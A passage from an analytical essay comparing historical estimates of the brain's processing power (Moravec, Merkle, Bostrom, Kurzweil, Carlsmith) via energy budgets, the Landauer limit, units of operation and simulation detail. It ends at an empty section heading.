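Lennie had adapted the 2001 budget to human neurons, which have longer fibres and more synapses. He estimated that one impulse, with all its effects, uses 2.4×10^9 molecules of ATP. The receiving side of the synapses accounts for 52% of this and the fibre for 33%. Dividing the total among 17,500 synapses gives about 137,000 molecules, or 1.2×10^-14 joule, per synaptic event. Lennie assumed that half of these events release no transmitter, so this figure is an average over successes and failures.

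Ten watts would then power about 8.5×10^14 events per second. Lennie's estimate of the ATP supply gives nearly the same figure. The neocortex uses 3.4×10^21 molecules a minute, enough for 4×10^14 synaptic events per second if it used them for nothing else. It uses 44% of the brain's energy, so the whole brain could power about 9×10^14. Applying Howarth and colleagues' correction to Lennie's impulse reduces the energy it needs by about a quarter and raises the maximum to roughly 1.2×10^15.

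| Basis of the price | Joules per synaptic event | Events per second on 10 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle: insulated fibre, one synapse per millimetre | 5×10^-15 | 2×10^15 |
| Merkle's fibre, 175 synapses per millimetre | 2.9×10^-17 | 3.5×10^17 |
| Thin bare fibre, 175 synapses per millimetre | 3.3×10^-16 | 3×10^16 |
| Lennie: fibre, cell and synapses | 1.2×10^-14 | 8.5×10^14 |
| Lennie, with cheaper impulses | 8.6×10^-15 | 1.2×10^15 |

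Merkle's answer was therefore close to what the later budgets imply, but only because two errors nearly cancelled. He allowed for far too few synapses and left out most of the energy needed to operate them.

A ceiling of about 10^15 events per second is some evidence against the larger estimates based on synapse counts. At Lennie's figure for energy use per event, Merkle's own 10^16 events per second would use almost 120 watts, and Kurzweil's 2×10^16 would use more than 230. A real brain cannot be handling that many events, though a simulation of it might need that many calculations.

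The brain must run well below the ceiling, because it also uses energy for other things. Howarth and colleagues put upkeep unrelated to signalling at 25% of energy use in rodent grey matter and up to 50% in the whole brain. Lennie estimates that impulses and their effects take only about 13% of the neocortex's energy, while keeping neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage takes 38%. In the cerebellum, maintaining the resting voltage takes more than half of the energy used for signalling, mainly because the many small neurons there have long, thin fibres.

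Lennie's estimate of how often neurons fire is much less certain than the ceiling. It depends on the energy left after other uses, so a modest error in estimating those uses has a large effect. He assumed that the sodium pumps use about half the cortex's energy. If they used 40%, his estimate of the average rate would fall from 0.16 Hz to 0.02 Hz, and if they used 60%, it would rise to 0.30 Hz. The ceiling wouldn't change, because he calculated it as if all the energy went to impulses.

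In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021), William Levy and Victoria Calvert separated the energy that neurons use to combine their inputs (computation) from the energy they use to send impulses and release transmitter (communication). Computation took about 0.1 watt and long-distance communication about 3.5 watts. This supports Merkle's view that moving signals is a major limit on the brain, but it is hard to reconcile with Howarth and colleagues' result that half the energy for signalling goes to the receiving side of synapses, which would seem to belong under computation. The disagreement matters less for estimating the maximum number of synaptic events, since each event requires both computation and communication.

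These energy estimates may still change. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review from December 2025, also concludes that the classic budgets overestimated the energy used by impulses, but suggests that they may have underestimated the energy used to recycle the small packets in which synapses store transmitter. When researchers stop a synapse from making ATP, it quickly becomes much worse at taking used packets back in. If recycling uses more energy than the budgets assumed, the ceiling would fall again.

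### The limit set by physics

Merkle's ceiling depends on how neurons are built, so a brain whose fibres and synapses used less energy per impulse could exceed it on the same 20 watts. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer described a more general limit, which applies to any physical device that erases information.

Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0 without keeping a record. Afterwards nobody can tell from the cell which value it held. The cell has gone from two possible states to one, which lowers its entropy, roughly the number of ways its parts could be arranged. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. The minimum heat for one bit is Boltzmann's constant, k, times the absolute temperature, T, times the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is:

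1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = about 3×10^-21 joule

Dividing 20 watts by this figure gives about 7×10^21 bit erasures per second, the total Carlsmith reports. Sandberg got 1.6×10^22 in 2016, but he used 1.3×10^-21 joule for the limit, less than half the correct value. Cold weather doesn't raise the total, because the brain has to pass its heat to the blood and skull, which stay warm.

The Landauer limit is over three million times higher than Merkle's ceiling, and it covers processes that his ceiling misses, such as computing by molecules inside a cell. It can therefore be used to test the most extreme estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom's table included Tuszynski's estimate of 10^28 operations per second from microtubules. If each operation erased one bit, the brain would have to give off at least 30 million watts. On the same assumption, Thagard's protein estimate would require about 300 watts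 as Sandberg and Bostrom listed it, but only 3 watts in the lower version that Carlsmith gives.

### How close the brain comes to the limit

Published estimates of the energy the brain uses to compute range from just above the theoretical minimum for erasing bits to a hundred million times that minimum. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a ratio of 1.26, at the low end of the range. It assumes that the brain can perform 6.24×10^18 operations per second and that each one erases 128 bits, which would take at least 2.37 watts. It compares this with the about 3 watts that the brain is thought to spend on computing and communication.

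The result depends almost entirely on the assumed number of operations. Three watts divided among 6.24×10^18 operations per second gives each operation the energy of five or six ATP molecules. A synaptic event uses about 137,000 by Lennie's budget, so the operations cannot be synaptic events. If the brain instead performed 10^15 operations per second and erased 8 bits in each, the minimum power would be 24 millionths of a watt, and the brain would be using more than 100,000 times that.

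*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than the Landauer limit allows. Its figures are 5×10^13 to 5×10^15 floating-point operations per joule for the brain and about 3.5×10^20 bit operations per joule at the limit. These units are not equivalent, since a floating-point operation handles many bits. The brain's figure also comes from dividing an assumed processing power by 20 watts, so the gap is not evidence for that processing power.

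Levy and Calvert found a gap of about 10^8 between the computational efficiency of a neuron and the best possible value. The energy budgets give a smaller gap without assuming anything about the brain's total processing power. Merkle's jump uses about 1.7 million times the Landauer minimum for one bit, and Lennie's synaptic event uses about 4 million times that minimum. If an event does the work of erasing several bits, the gap is correspondingly smaller.

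Jacob Cannell and his critics argued at length online about, among other things, how many bits' worth of work a synapse does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had estimated that the brain was about six orders of magnitude less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell called this badly mistaken. He argued that a synapse performs an analog multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a switch, that reliable switching takes many times the Landauer minimum, and that wiring uses most of the energy. He estimated that an analog multiplication with 8-bit precision takes about 6,000 electronvolts, or roughly 10^-15 joule.

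*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post written in reply, disputes each step. A machine can in principle recover most of the energy it uses to store a bit reliably, so only the Landauer minimum has to be lost when it erases the bit. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Physics also doesn't require the multiplication to be analog. By the post's calculation, a digital one could use less than 0.32 electronvolts, or about 5×10^-20 joule.

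By Lennie's estimate, a synaptic event uses about twelve times the minimum energy Cannell gives and more than 200,000 times the minimum the post gives. Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which throw away the energy of every bit they erase, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. Much of the dispute was therefore about the meaning of "limit". The post is right about thermodynamics, but Cannell's figure is a claim about what engineers can build, and it could remain correct for a long time even if it isn't a law of nature.

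### Whether the limit applies to FLOP/s

An ordinary floating-point operation takes in two numbers and produces one of the same length, so it erases about as many bits as one of the numbers contains. Carlsmith therefore calculates that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s using 8-bit numbers. A computer with the multiplier circuits of today's chips, which erase many more bits, could perform only about 10^19 FLOP/s, even if each erasure used no more than the minimum energy.

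These figures do not strictly limit how many FLOP/s a computer needs to match the brain. The brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, and imitating a process that erases few bits may still take many of them. Carlsmith's example is factoring a product of two primes. Each product has only one such pair of factors, and each pair has only one product, so in principle nothing has to be erased, but a computer may need an enormous amount of arithmetic to find the factors. In theory, a fully reversible machine could perform very complicated calculations with hardly any erasure.

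David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubted that reversible computing would save energy overall. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he pointed out that such a machine has to store enough information to undo its steps. That information and the old input must be erased before the machine can be used again, which cancels the saving. Michael Frank, another of Carlsmith's experts, thought that some processes in the brain might be close to reversible and play a part in its computing.

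Wolpert accepted the figure for bit erasures as a rough first bound, but not one that a physics journal would publish. Landauer's formula describes a simple device in contact with surroundings at a single temperature, whereas a brain continually takes in new information and performs many computations at once. A rigorous calculation would be a large research project. He expected the true number of erasures to be far lower, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send one bit along a fibre. He thought some biological processes are less wasteful, such as protein assembly, which comes within about two orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit.

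On the other hand, Wolpert pointed out that a brain carries out some operations directly through its chemistry, and a computer that had to simulate that chemistry might need far more operations than the brain does. This would matter to someone copying a brain in detail, but less to someone who wanted only a machine with the same abilities.

Most of the experts Carlsmith consulted on the question thought that matching the brain would take fewer FLOP/s, probably by several orders of magnitude, than the maximum number of bits the brain could erase per second. He largely deferred to them and put the chance that it would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. Even the figure for present-day circuits, 10^19, is a hundred times Bostrom's 10^17, so the Landauer limit cannot help in choosing among the main estimates of 1988 to 1999.

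## What counts as one operation

Forecasters who used the retina, synapse and energy methods all expressed their estimates in operations per second, but they counted different things as operations. Moravec counted the instructions in a computer program. Merkle counted additions in the retina, pulses arriving at synapses in the whole brain, and millimetres of impulse travel in his energy calculation. Freitas and Bostrom counted bits.

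There is no fixed rate for converting between these units. Bits measure how much information a signal carries, regardless of how much computing is needed to process it. Millimetres measure how far an impulse travels, and travelling ten times as far does not involve ten times as much arithmetic. A synaptic event is a physical change in a cell, and the computing needed to reproduce it depends on which of its effects a program has to copy.

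Freitas treated a synaptic event as one bit, or 1/64 of a floating-point operation. Carlsmith describes two later estimates that assigned far more computation to each event. In 2010 Sarpeshkar counted at least 50 operations per event: one to multiply the signal by the strength of the synapse, 40 to follow its effect over 20 milliseconds, and about 10 for learning. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed 1,000 operations per event to cover interactions between inputs in a neuron's branches.

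AI Impacts used the performance of supercomputers to convert the brain's synaptic events into floating-point operations. Engineers sometimes rate supercomputers in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links in a large network that a machine can follow each second. Eight supercomputers typically followed one link for about every 530 floating-point operations they could perform. A pulse crossing a synapse also follows a link in a network, so AI Impacts applied the same ratio to the brain. Its estimate of 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 synaptic events per second became 9×10^15 to 3.4×10^17 FLOP/s. Both ranges describe the same brain activity, but the second is higher because these supercomputers could perform many more arithmetic operations per second than they could follow links.

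| Estimate | Operations allowed per synaptic event |
|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | 1/64 |
| Merkle, 1989 | 1 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | at least 50 |
| Leitl, 1997 | 100 |
| AI Impacts, converted from TEPS | about 530 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 1,000 |

Even the two standard units of computer speed, MIPS and FLOP/s, don't convert reliably. Sandberg and Bostrom compared historical machines' ratings in both units and found that the two tended to rise together, but the ratio between them varied at least a hundredfold. Treating Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second as 10^14 FLOP/s could easily introduce a tenfold error.

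### What MIPS leaves out

In the 1998 commentary to which Hanson contributed, Sandberg called the use of MIPS "a big problem". A machine's rating depends on the test program and on the design of the chip, since some chips do in one instruction what others do in several. He thought MIPS probably worked for similar programs on similar machines, but doubted that it gave useful information about systems as different as a computer and a brain. He accepted it for lack of anything better, and because the uncertainty matters less in an order-of-magnitude estimate.

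Moravec answered that MIPS was just a convenient common notation. He took his figures for recent machines from benchmark suites, sets of test programs that exercise a computer's memory as well as its arithmetic. Different suites usually gave results within a factor of two of each other. This answer is reasonable for comparing computers, but it doesn't help with the brain, because nobody can run a benchmark suite on one.

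Moravec had also encountered the problem in 1992, when he tried to run a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors linked in a grid. The program had to keep matching up two separate grids of data, and the processors spent so long passing data around that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. The processors' combined speed would have been a poor guide to how fast his program would run.

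Brain simulations now run into the same difficulty. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are memory capacity and the speed of the connections between processors, ahead of raw processing power. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that a human-scale simulation using the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors, which would spend most of their time moving data. Carlsmith deliberately excludes this problem from his estimates by assuming that the machine has enough memory and communication to keep its arithmetic units busy, so his figures don't show which actual computer could do the job.

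### Copying the result or copying the parts

Much of the disagreement over units comes from different views of what the machine has to reproduce. Moravec wanted a program that gets the same results as a group of neurons, by whatever means. Bostrom's figure of 10^17 operations per second would be enough to simulate every neuron.

Bostrom explained why his estimate was higher than Moravec's. Dividing Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second among 10^11 neurons leaves 1,000 per neuron. Bostrom interpreted this as enough for highly efficient programs that do the work of modules of about 1,000 neurons, at a million instructions per second each. Simulating the same 1,000 neurons individually, with Bostrom's own figures for synapses, firing rate and bits, takes 2.5 billion operations per second.

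Moravec's budget is too small for even a very crude copy of each neuron. One of the simplest models in common use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, tracks a single voltage. Inputs push the voltage up or down, it leaks back towards its resting level, and the model fires and resets when the voltage crosses a threshold. The 2025 report estimates that this takes 4 to 40 floating-point operations per millisecond, or 4,000 to 40,000 per second. That is 4 to 40 times what Moravec allowed, so his figure only makes sense if programs can replace whole groups of neurons.

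He thought they could, which is why he had told Sandberg to judge a system by its final computation and not by its switching. He described the brain as "stuck with shallow masses of very slow components", which limits the methods it can use. Merkle estimated that a signal can pass through at most 100 synapses in the time it takes to recognise an image. A computer can perform millions of steps in sequence in that time, reusing earlier results, and may need far fewer steps in total.

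### How much redundancy there is

Bostrom regarded 10^17 as an upper figure because groups of neurons often duplicate one another's signals. He used Moravec's estimate, which was a thousandth of his own, to suggest how much computing an efficient program might save. Moravec had based that estimate on the retina, whose job engineers knew how to do efficiently. Bostrom saw no reason to expect less redundancy in the cortex than in the retina, and if anything he expected more, because edge detection is a low-level task that evolution and learning have probably optimised better.

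The argument is reasonable, but the thousandfold gap is a poor measure of redundancy. Bostrom's firing rate of 100 Hz was probably at least a hundred times too high. At 1 Hz, his unrounded product of 2.5×10^17 falls to 2.5×10^15. Counting each synaptic event as one operation, rather than as five bits, reduces it to 5×10^14, which is only five times Moravec's figure. Neurons may well duplicate one another's work on a large scale, but most of the gap he attributed to redundancy came from his choice of inputs.

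### Whether anyone can find the efficient programs

Bostrom raised the difficulty with Moravec's figure that an efficient program may exist without anybody knowing how to write it. Researchers might learn how to replace 1,000-neuron modules only by studying a working simulation of a whole brain. In that case, the first human-level machine would need the larger amount of computing, and the savings would come later.

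Moravec acknowledged in 2000 that copying the brain neuron by neuron rules out the most efficient programs but makes the programmer's job simpler. A good neuron model and a wiring diagram would be enough, so nobody would have to work out how a group of neurons detects an edge. Much more abstract programs might run on existing computers, as McCarthy believed, but Moravec thought that devising them could take geniuses lifetimes of work.

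Moravec was optimistic about the middle course because evolution had already produced human nervous systems from simple ones through small, useful improvements. He estimated that this took at most about 10^18 survival experiments, and expected engineers to need far fewer because they could plan ahead and borrow from biology. The evolutionary precedent shows that intelligence can develop by small steps, but not that those steps lead to a program as efficient as Moravec's, since evolution worked on neurons rather than code for a fast serial processor.

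Machine learning has since let engineers produce programs that they could not have written by hand, but finding such a program through training also takes computation. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a network that recognises objects in photographs. It needs about 10^10 floating-point operations to classify one image, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. An estimate of the computation needed to run a brain-like program therefore leaves out the computation needed to find it, which may be larger.

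### Complexity inside neurons

Other critics thought forecasters had underestimated the neuron itself. Hughes accused Moravec of ignoring the structures inside neurons, namely microtubules. He wrote that if microtubules turned out to be vital to a neuron's computing, Moravec would have to raise his estimates by at least two orders of magnitude.

Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, replied to Hughes that he saw no evidence that microtubules had anything to do with computing in the brain. All cells with a nucleus contain them, so he asked why minds should depend so heavily on brains. He challenged advocates of the microtubule theory to explain the behaviour of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, before moving on to people. He added that the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the flow of ions through a cell's membrane, already described the behaviour of neurons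 in a dish very well.

Duch's point about other cells isn't decisive, because neurons could use the same structure differently. His demand for evidence is harder to answer. Still, he didn't think neurons were simple. He told Moravec that researchers could simulate a few pulse-firing neurons well or many crudely, and that the crude ones could not do the same job.

Carlsmith argues that a process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A program that gets those signals right can therefore ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. Moravec had defended his retina estimate against Hughes in much the same way. However, the rule such a program needs to turn a neuron's inputs into its outputs could still be very complicated.

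Much of the complication may lie in the dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's inputs. Dendrites can combine inputs locally and produce their own electrical spikes, whereas simple models add up all the inputs at the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body.

Local processing need not require much more computing. Carlsmith gives the example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 operations, and a final rule that decides the output takes perhaps 10, for a total of 1,010. Suppose the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, and each branch adds up its own 100 and applies its own 10-operation rule before passing on the result. The total is then 1,120, only 11% more. But this assumes the program processes every input at every time step. If it updates synapses only when a pulse arrives,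 as an efficient program would, but still has to recalculate the branches every millisecond, that recalculation could raise the total a hundredfold or more.

Probably the best evidence for a much higher figure comes from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues. As Carlsmith describes it, they started with a detailed simulation of one large neuron from the cortex and fed random inputs to its synapses. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the neuron's voltage and pulses, millisecond by millisecond. Smaller and simpler networks failed, but one with seven layers did this very accurately, accounting for 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

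Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, which opens fully only when the transmitter arrives at a patch of membrane that is already active. Nearby inputs can therefore strengthen one another. When the team removed this effect from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network needs about 2×10^10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons would take 2×10^21 FLOP/s, 20 million times Moravec's total.

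The brain may not need nearly this much, for several reasons. The researchers thought that a smaller network would probably be enough. They also required very precise predictions, and nobody knows whether the brain depends on such precision. And a neuron that takes a large network to predict doesn't necessarily do the work of a large network. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does, even though meteorologists may need a supercomputer to predict one.

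To avoid this last objection, the team suggested trying to teach a real cortical neuron a task that the network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do far more than the forecasters assumed. Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, was very sceptical that it would work.

Simpler models have also done well. Carlsmith lists a 2003 study in which a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in a detailed neuron model's responses, compared with 82% for a single layer. The target was also a simulation, and the network had less to predict. Neuroscientists can't yet record or control all the inputs to a living neuron at once, so they can't directly check any of these models under natural conditions.

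Because the evidence is thin, much depends on where a researcher places the burden of proof. Some of the experts Carlsmith interviewed started from simple models that had worked and wanted evidence that more detail was necessary, while others started from the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence that something could safely be left out. Stephen Larson, who worked on simulating a worm with 302 neurons, preferred to assume the worst case until somebody showed otherwise.

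The 2025 report still treats the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question. It recommends settling the question by experiment in worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers could gather wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animals. Schons describes an encouraging first result, a 2024 model of the fruit fly's brain that combined the real wiring of about 140,000 neurons with simple rules for how each one responds. The model's activity in response to sugar matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and it reproduced some feeding and grooming. However, most of the simulated brain was silent, and the model could not learn or fly. The result shows that simple neurons can be enough for some behaviour, but it is far from showing that they are enough for all of it.

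### How the requirement grows with detail

Sandberg and Bostrom worked out in 2008 how much computing a simulation would need at different levels of detail. They multiplied the number of things to simulate by the number of operations each needs per time step and by the number of time steps per second. Their scale has eleven levels, and they gave totals for eight of them.

| Level | Finest detail in the simulation | Things to simulate | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
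|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Pulses of individual neurons | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in parts of neurons | 10^15 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10^19 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
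| 9 | Positions of protein complexes | 10^21 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The total grows by 28 orders of magnitude. Shorter time steps account for 13 and the larger number of parts for 12. The other three come from operations per part, which rise from 1 at level 3 to 10 at level 4 and 1,000 from level 5 onwards. At level 4, these inputs give 10^19, ten times the listed total. Carlsmith also noticed this inconsistency.

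The larger totals describe the work of simulating chemistry on a computer, which can be much greater than the useful computing the chemistry does. A commenter on AI Impacts' page gave an example. An ordinary embedded processor can reproduce everything a 1970s Z80 chip does. Simulating a few large molecules and the smaller ones around them takes a powerful computer, even though the molecules don't do more useful computing than the Z80.

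Stopping at a coarser level requires assuming that the finer details average out, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Engineers can predict the light from a laser without following every atom, but they can't ignore the small eddies in a turbulent fluid, because those affect the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the brain probably allowed a cut-off somewhere, possibly at the synapse. They also cited an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances don't always average out.

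At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most participants expected copying a brain to require levels 4 to 6, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first attempts might need level 8 or 9. The majority's range is far higher than the estimates that three of the participants, Merkle, Freitas and Leitl, had published, partly because the question had changed. Participants were discussing how to reproduce a particular person's brain, including its memories, while Moravec had wanted a machine with the same abilities that would not have to resemble anyone.

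Sandberg and Bostrom also assigned levels to the older estimates, placing Moravec's at level 3 and Kurzweil's from 1999 at level 4. They put Bostrom's at level 5, though his calculation contains no voltages or currents and would fit better at level 4. By their own method, level 5 takes 100,000 times as much computing as his estimate of 10^17.

Another row in their list of estimates is probably a thousand times too low. It multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10,000 compartments per neuron and by the 1,200 operations needed to run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations in each compartment, for a total of 1.2×10^18 FLOP/s. But those 1,200 operations cover only one millisecond, so a full second would take 1.2×10^21 operations, which is much closer to the total for level 5.

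### Enough computing and equivalent computing

Carlsmith thought it was confused to ask how much computing power is "equivalent" to a brain. Suppose a town has a steel bridge and wants to build another out of bricks. Nobody can say how many bricks are equivalent to the steel bridge without a more specific question. But an engineer can work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, even if a cleverer design would use half as many.

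He distinguished four things that people might mean by equivalence. The first is the least computing that could perform the brain's tasks by any method, which seems to be what Moravec meant. The second is the least computing for a machine that works in a brain-like way, and Bostrom's upper figure belongs here. The third is the least computing for a machine that people could actually find how to build, and the objection that nobody could find Moravec's efficient programs concerns this meaning. The fourth is some other analogy with engineered computers. The numbers can therefore differ without contradicting one another.

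Carlsmith asked only how much processing power would be enough, given the right software. He began with 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. One operation per event would cover a simple model, in which each pulse adds a fixed amount to the receiving cell's voltage. He allowed up to 100 operations per event to cover Sarpeshkar's more detailed model of a synapse and leave a margin for processes he might have missed. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

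He then turned to what determines when a neuron fires. The least demanding model he considered needs about 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A model with one set of Hodgkin-Huxley equations per neuron needs about 10^17, which he thought was probably more than necessary. For learning, he again allowed 1 to 100 operations per synaptic event, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. He expected other chemical signals to add little, since most are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than pulses. The overall range therefore stayed at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

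Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. He described these as personal judgements on a question neuroscientists don't agree on. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

Bostrom's 10^17 holds up well as an estimate of how much processing power is enough, even though he assumed far too high a firing rate. It matches the top of Carlsmith's range, which assumes fewer synaptic events but allows generously for the computation in each one. Moravec's 10^14 is also within the range, but the figure Carlsmith considers more likely than not to be enough is ten times as large, at 10^15.

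## Which assumptions produced the spread

The lowest of the main results is Moravec's 10^13 operations per second from 1988, and the highest is Bostrom's 10^17 from 1998. Bostrom rounded his figure down from 2.5×10^17, so the full gap is a factor of 25,000. Both men multiplied their inputs to get their totals, so the gap is the product of the ratios between matching inputs. When the ratios are expressed in orders of magnitude, they can be added instead. A fivefold difference is 0.7 of an order, a twofold difference is 0.3, and the full factor of 25,000 is 4.4 orders.

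### Differences among the synapse counts

Bostrom's unrounded total is 12.5 times Kurzweil's 2×10^16. Bostrom assumed five times as many synapses, half the firing rate, and five operations per synaptic event instead of one. His total is 25 times Merkle's 10^16. He assumed half as many synapses as Merkle but ten times the firing rate, and again counted five operations per event instead of one.

Correcting the firing rate would not have brought the three totals closer together. If all three had used 1 Hz, Kurzweil would have got 10^14, Merkle 10^15 and Bostrom 2.5×10^15, and the highest would still have been 25 times the lowest. All three used rates that were too high, which mostly raised all the estimates together.

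Carlsmith reviewed nine estimates of this kind, published between 1989 and 2017, with totals from about 10^12 to 10^17. He concluded that the totals varied mainly because of different synapse counts and firing rates, and that the methods differed little.

Seven of the ten calculations from the 1980s and 1990s count one operation per synaptic event, so they differ only in their other factors. Operations per event matter more in explaining the gap between the extremes. Bostrom's unrounded total is 160,000 times the 1.6×10^12 FLOP/s that Freitas's inputs give. Bostrom assumed 50 times as many synapses (1.7 orders of magnitude), ten times the firing rate (1 order) and 320 times as many operations per event (2.5 orders). The last factor accounts for nearly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

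Carlsmith noted that the estimates use different units. If Freitas had stopped at 10^14 bits per second, before dividing by 64, the gap would be 3.4 orders of magnitude, and synapse counts and firing rates would explain 2.7 of them. So Carlsmith's finding holds fairly well among authors who count the same thing.

### From Moravec's total to Bostrom's

Moravec and Bostrom both assumed 10^11 neurons, so their totals can be compared per neuron, although Moravec's calculation doesn't use synapses or firing rates as Bostrom's does. Moravec's 1998 estimate works out to 1,000 operations per second per neuron and Bostrom's to 2.5 million, a difference of 2,500 times, or 3.4 orders of magnitude. The remaining order of magnitude in the spread comes from the tenfold rise in Moravec's scale factor between 1988 and 1998.

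Dividing Moravec's total among synapses breaks down the factor of 2,500 further. He thought the brain had 10^14 synapses, so his 10^14 instructions per second come to one instruction per synapse per second. Bostrom assumed five times as many synapses, 100 pulses per second at each, and five operations per pulse, and 5 × 100 × 5 is 2,500. Moravec didn't reason this way, and the division only serves to put all the comparisons in the same terms. The table treats his one instruction per synapse per second as one pulse per second.

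| Comparison | Scale factor | Synapses | Pulses per second | Operations per pulse | Total ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom ÷ Kurzweil | – | ×5 | ×½ | ×5 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Bostrom ÷ Merkle's synapse count | – | ×½ | ×10 | ×5 | 25 | 1.4 |
| Bostrom ÷ Moravec, 1998 | – | ×5 | ×100 | ×5 | 2,500 | 3.4 |
| Moravec, 1998 ÷ Moravec, 1988 | ×10 | – | – | – | 10 | 1.0 |
| Bostrom ÷ Moravec, 1988 | ×10 | ×5 | ×100 | ×5 | 25,000 | 4.4 |

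The firing rate makes by far the largest difference. If Bostrom had kept his 5×10^14 synapses but used 0.2 Hz, close to Lennie's main estimate for the cortex, and one operation per event, he would have got 10^14, the same as Moravec.

Moravec and Bostrom also drew different conclusions about memory, though both allowed about one byte per synapse. Moravec's numbers work out to one operation per second for each byte, compared with 500 for Bostrom's. Bostrom concluded that processing speed would limit a neuron-by-neuron simulation before memory did.

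### The synapse formula applied to the retina

Moravec estimated the retina's computing directly, without a scale factor, so the retina is a good place to compare the two approaches. With Bostrom's inputs, its 10^8 neurons come to:

10^8 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 pulses per second × 5 bits = 2.5×10^14 operations per second

Moravec's figure was 10^9. The two figures differ by a factor of 250,000, or 5.4 orders of magnitude. That factor is a hundred times the ratio between the two men's 1998 totals for the whole brain.

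The extra factor of 100 comes from Moravec's decision to scale by volume. His retina estimate works out to ten instructions per second for each retinal neuron, while his total for the brain works out to 1,000 for each neuron. If he had scaled by neuron count, the figure would have stayed at ten and the total would have been 10^12, which is 250,000 times smaller than Bostrom's, the same ratio as the retina gap. That gap is therefore the product of the 2,500-fold difference per brain neuron and the factor of 100 from scaling by volume instead of neuron count.

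The formula almost certainly overestimates the retina's processing power. Its estimate exceeds even the 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s that two neural networks would need to predict the firing of a million ganglion cells, and those networks probably do more arithmetic than necessary.

But Bostrom never meant the formula for the retina, and it fits badly there because most retinal cells don't fire pulses. The light-sensitive cells, for example, signal through smooth changes in voltage, so a firing rate has no clear meaning for them. Ganglion cells do fire, and applying the formula to the million of them alone gives 2.5×10^12, which is still 2,500 times Moravec's figure.

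Retinal neurons also seem to have far fewer synapses than Bostrom's formula assumes. Sarpeshkar estimated that the retina has about a billion synapses, or ten per neuron instead of 5,000. With that number, the formula gives 5×10^11 operations per second. Carlsmith couldn't tell where Sarpeshkar had found the figure, so it may be very inaccurate.

If the figure is roughly right, it also explains the gap between two estimates in Merkle's article. He got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second by scaling up the retina, but 10^16 by counting synapses. He suggested that the additions in his retina calculation were higher-level operations than synaptic events, so it was not surprising that the brain performed fewer of them. But the two methods agree for the retina itself, where a billion synapses at Merkle's rate of 10 pulses per second make 10^10 events per second, the same as the number of additions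 he estimated.

The methods differ only when Merkle scales up by the ratio of neurons, which was at most 10,000. His estimate of 10^15 synapses in the brain is a million times the retina's billion synapses, and multiplying 10^10 by a million instead gives 10^16. So his choice of scale factor could explain the whole gap, even if the operations are equally powerful.

Carlsmith's factors for scaling from the retina to the whole brain were 1,000 to 10,000 by neuron count, about 4,000 by energy use, 4,000 to 100,000 by mass or volume, and 100,000 to 1,000,000 by synapse count. Moravec's factor of 100,000 depended on underestimating the retina's size, but it is also the low end of the synapse range. Someone who thinks that the amount of computation rises with the number of synapses could therefore keep Moravec's total of 10^14 for a different reason.

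### Ranking the assumptions

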